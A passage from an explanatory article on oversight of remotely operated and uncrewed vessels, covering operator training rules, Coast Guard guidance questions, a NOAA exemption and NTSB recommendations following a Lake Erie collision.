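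Remote operators should meet at least the international training standard for seafarers and have extra training in remote work. They should also help validate the system before it is certified, which gives them a chance to find confusing modes early. But when operators renew their own certificates, authorities may accept remote work in place of sea service, so an officer could stay qualified for years without going to sea while their ship sense faded. Under the code, watch duties should maintain attention, but it sets no maximum watch length of its own and relies on existing rest rules.

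### US guidance and recommendations

The Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* (2026), issued on 1 June, is not binding on operators either. It tells local Coast Guard officers what to ask about an uncrewed vessel. An operator should be ready to explain:

- which control modes the vessel has and when a person intervenes
- what happens if communications or propulsion fail
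- how the company trains its operators
- how the vessel and its operator will keep a proper lookout

These are good questions, and an officer who gets poor answers can restrict the operation until someone has assessed the risk. But the guidance doesn't set a standard for a good answer or limit the number of vessels per operator. It also depends on the Coast Guard knowing about the operation. A Coast Guard notice in Professional Mariner's *Safety alert* urges operators to tell the local captain of the port, the officer responsible, as early as they can.

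The rules are stricter for ships that require inspection. Local officers can't set the crew below the legal minimum, and any plan to move watchkeepers off the bridge or out of the engine room has to go to headquarters. The Coast Guard encourages owners to record hours of use and alarms received during supervised trials. These records would be more useful if they also included how long operators took to respond and how often two calls overlapped, because both affect how many vessels one person can supervise.

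The guidance does not cover NOAA's research craft up to 35 feet long, because Congress treated them separately in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. The Coast Guard can still intervene if there is an immediate safety or security concern. This exemption would have covered the vessel in the Lake Erie collision.

That makes the NTSB's recommendations to NOAA more important than they may look. Schuler reports that the NTSB addressed three of its six October 2026 recommendations to NOAA, asking it to test its vessels against the kinds of traffic they are likely to meet and to match remote monitoring to each vessel's actual autonomy, surroundings and mode. Under the monitoring recommendation, a vessel on a busy lake in "adapted hold", a mode in which it can't avoid other boats, would need someone actively keeping a lookout with the cameras on.

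The NTSB also urged SeaTrac to make the SP-48 easier to see and detect, which would help other boats avoid it even when the operator's attention lapses. The board asked the Coast Guard to develop national standards for visibility, collision avoidance and safe navigation, and to put them into federal regulations. Binding standards would do more than guidance, but they will probably take years to write, while NOAA can change its own monitoring procedures much sooner.
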